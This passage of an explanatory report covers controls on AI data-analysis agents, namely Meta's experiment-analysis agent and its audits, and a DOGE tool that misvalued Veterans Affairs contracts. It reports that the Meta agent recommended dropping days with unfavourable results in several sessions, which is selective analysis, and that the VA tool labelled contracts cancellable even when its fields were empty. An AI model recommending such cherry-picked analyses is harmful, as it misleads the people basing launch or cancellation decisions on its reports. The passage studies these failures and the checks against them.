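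The developers first let the model write Python to fetch results, which was slow and caused many errors. The model now mostly uses commands that check a request before running it. These commands reject dates outside the experiment and skip days that the platform has excluded. Every request for results also triggers a data-integrity check. Another program blocks a report if a section is empty or if a table can't be traced to the code that produced it. The team runs test questions with known answers every day to catch new faults.

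The agent was less reliable where these controls didn't apply. Correctness, as judged by another language model, "dropped meaningfully" when the agent drafted free-form answers for an internal question forum. The agent can also fail to load the instructions for a task, which produces no error message. Its answers improved when its reference library contained only material that experts had checked, because the company's wider documentation contained contradictions.

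The agent suggested bad analyses even though its calculations were exact. In several sessions, it recommended dropping days with unfavourable results. Some users invited this, for instance by asking whether any seven-day period was statistically significant. In a four-week test of a change with no effect, checking each week separately gives about a 19% chance of at least one false positive, and trying all 22 possible seven-day periods raises that chance further. The correction for selective analysis in the last section addresses an agent's own choices, but here users were also choosing which results to look for.

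Meta now audits completed sessions for three things: searches across measures or time periods for a significant result, exclusions made after seeing the data, and decisions to extend a test after seeing its results. Staff may explore freely when looking for a fault, but they should base launch decisions on the measures, success criteria and duration they fixed beforehand. Daley and colleagues do not report how often the agent gave bad advice or how many cases the audits miss, so their account supports the design but does not measure how well it works.

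### The Veterans Affairs contracts

A failure in the US government shows what can happen without such controls. In March 2025, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team in the Trump administration, built a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000. ProPublica found in June 2025 that it had valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

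The tool used older OpenAI models and gave them only the first 10,000 characters of each document. The models had to extract the contract's value from that text, although ProPublica noted that a public database already held accurate figures. Sometimes a model picked an unrelated number from the page. For a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to move patients, a model marked every field "not found" and still labelled the contract munchable.

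Basic checks would probably have exposed these errors. Counting how often each value occurred would have revealed more than 1,000 identical amounts, which add up to over $34 billion. The department had about 76,000 contracts, so a random sample of 300 would have had a better than 95% chance of including at least one of these amounts. A comparison with the public database would have covered them all. A simple rule could also have prevented a verdict whenever the fields were empty.

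Lavingia acknowledged mistakes but said that department staff later corrected the contract values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The department said its employees reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had cancelled, but this doesn't show that the tool's errors caused the cancellations. ProPublica reported that two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and raised concerns about the tool in the same letter.

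Human review is a weak safeguard if the reviewers lack time or information. Before Lavingia joined, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract the team wanted to cancel, and one internal email limited their justification to 255 characters.
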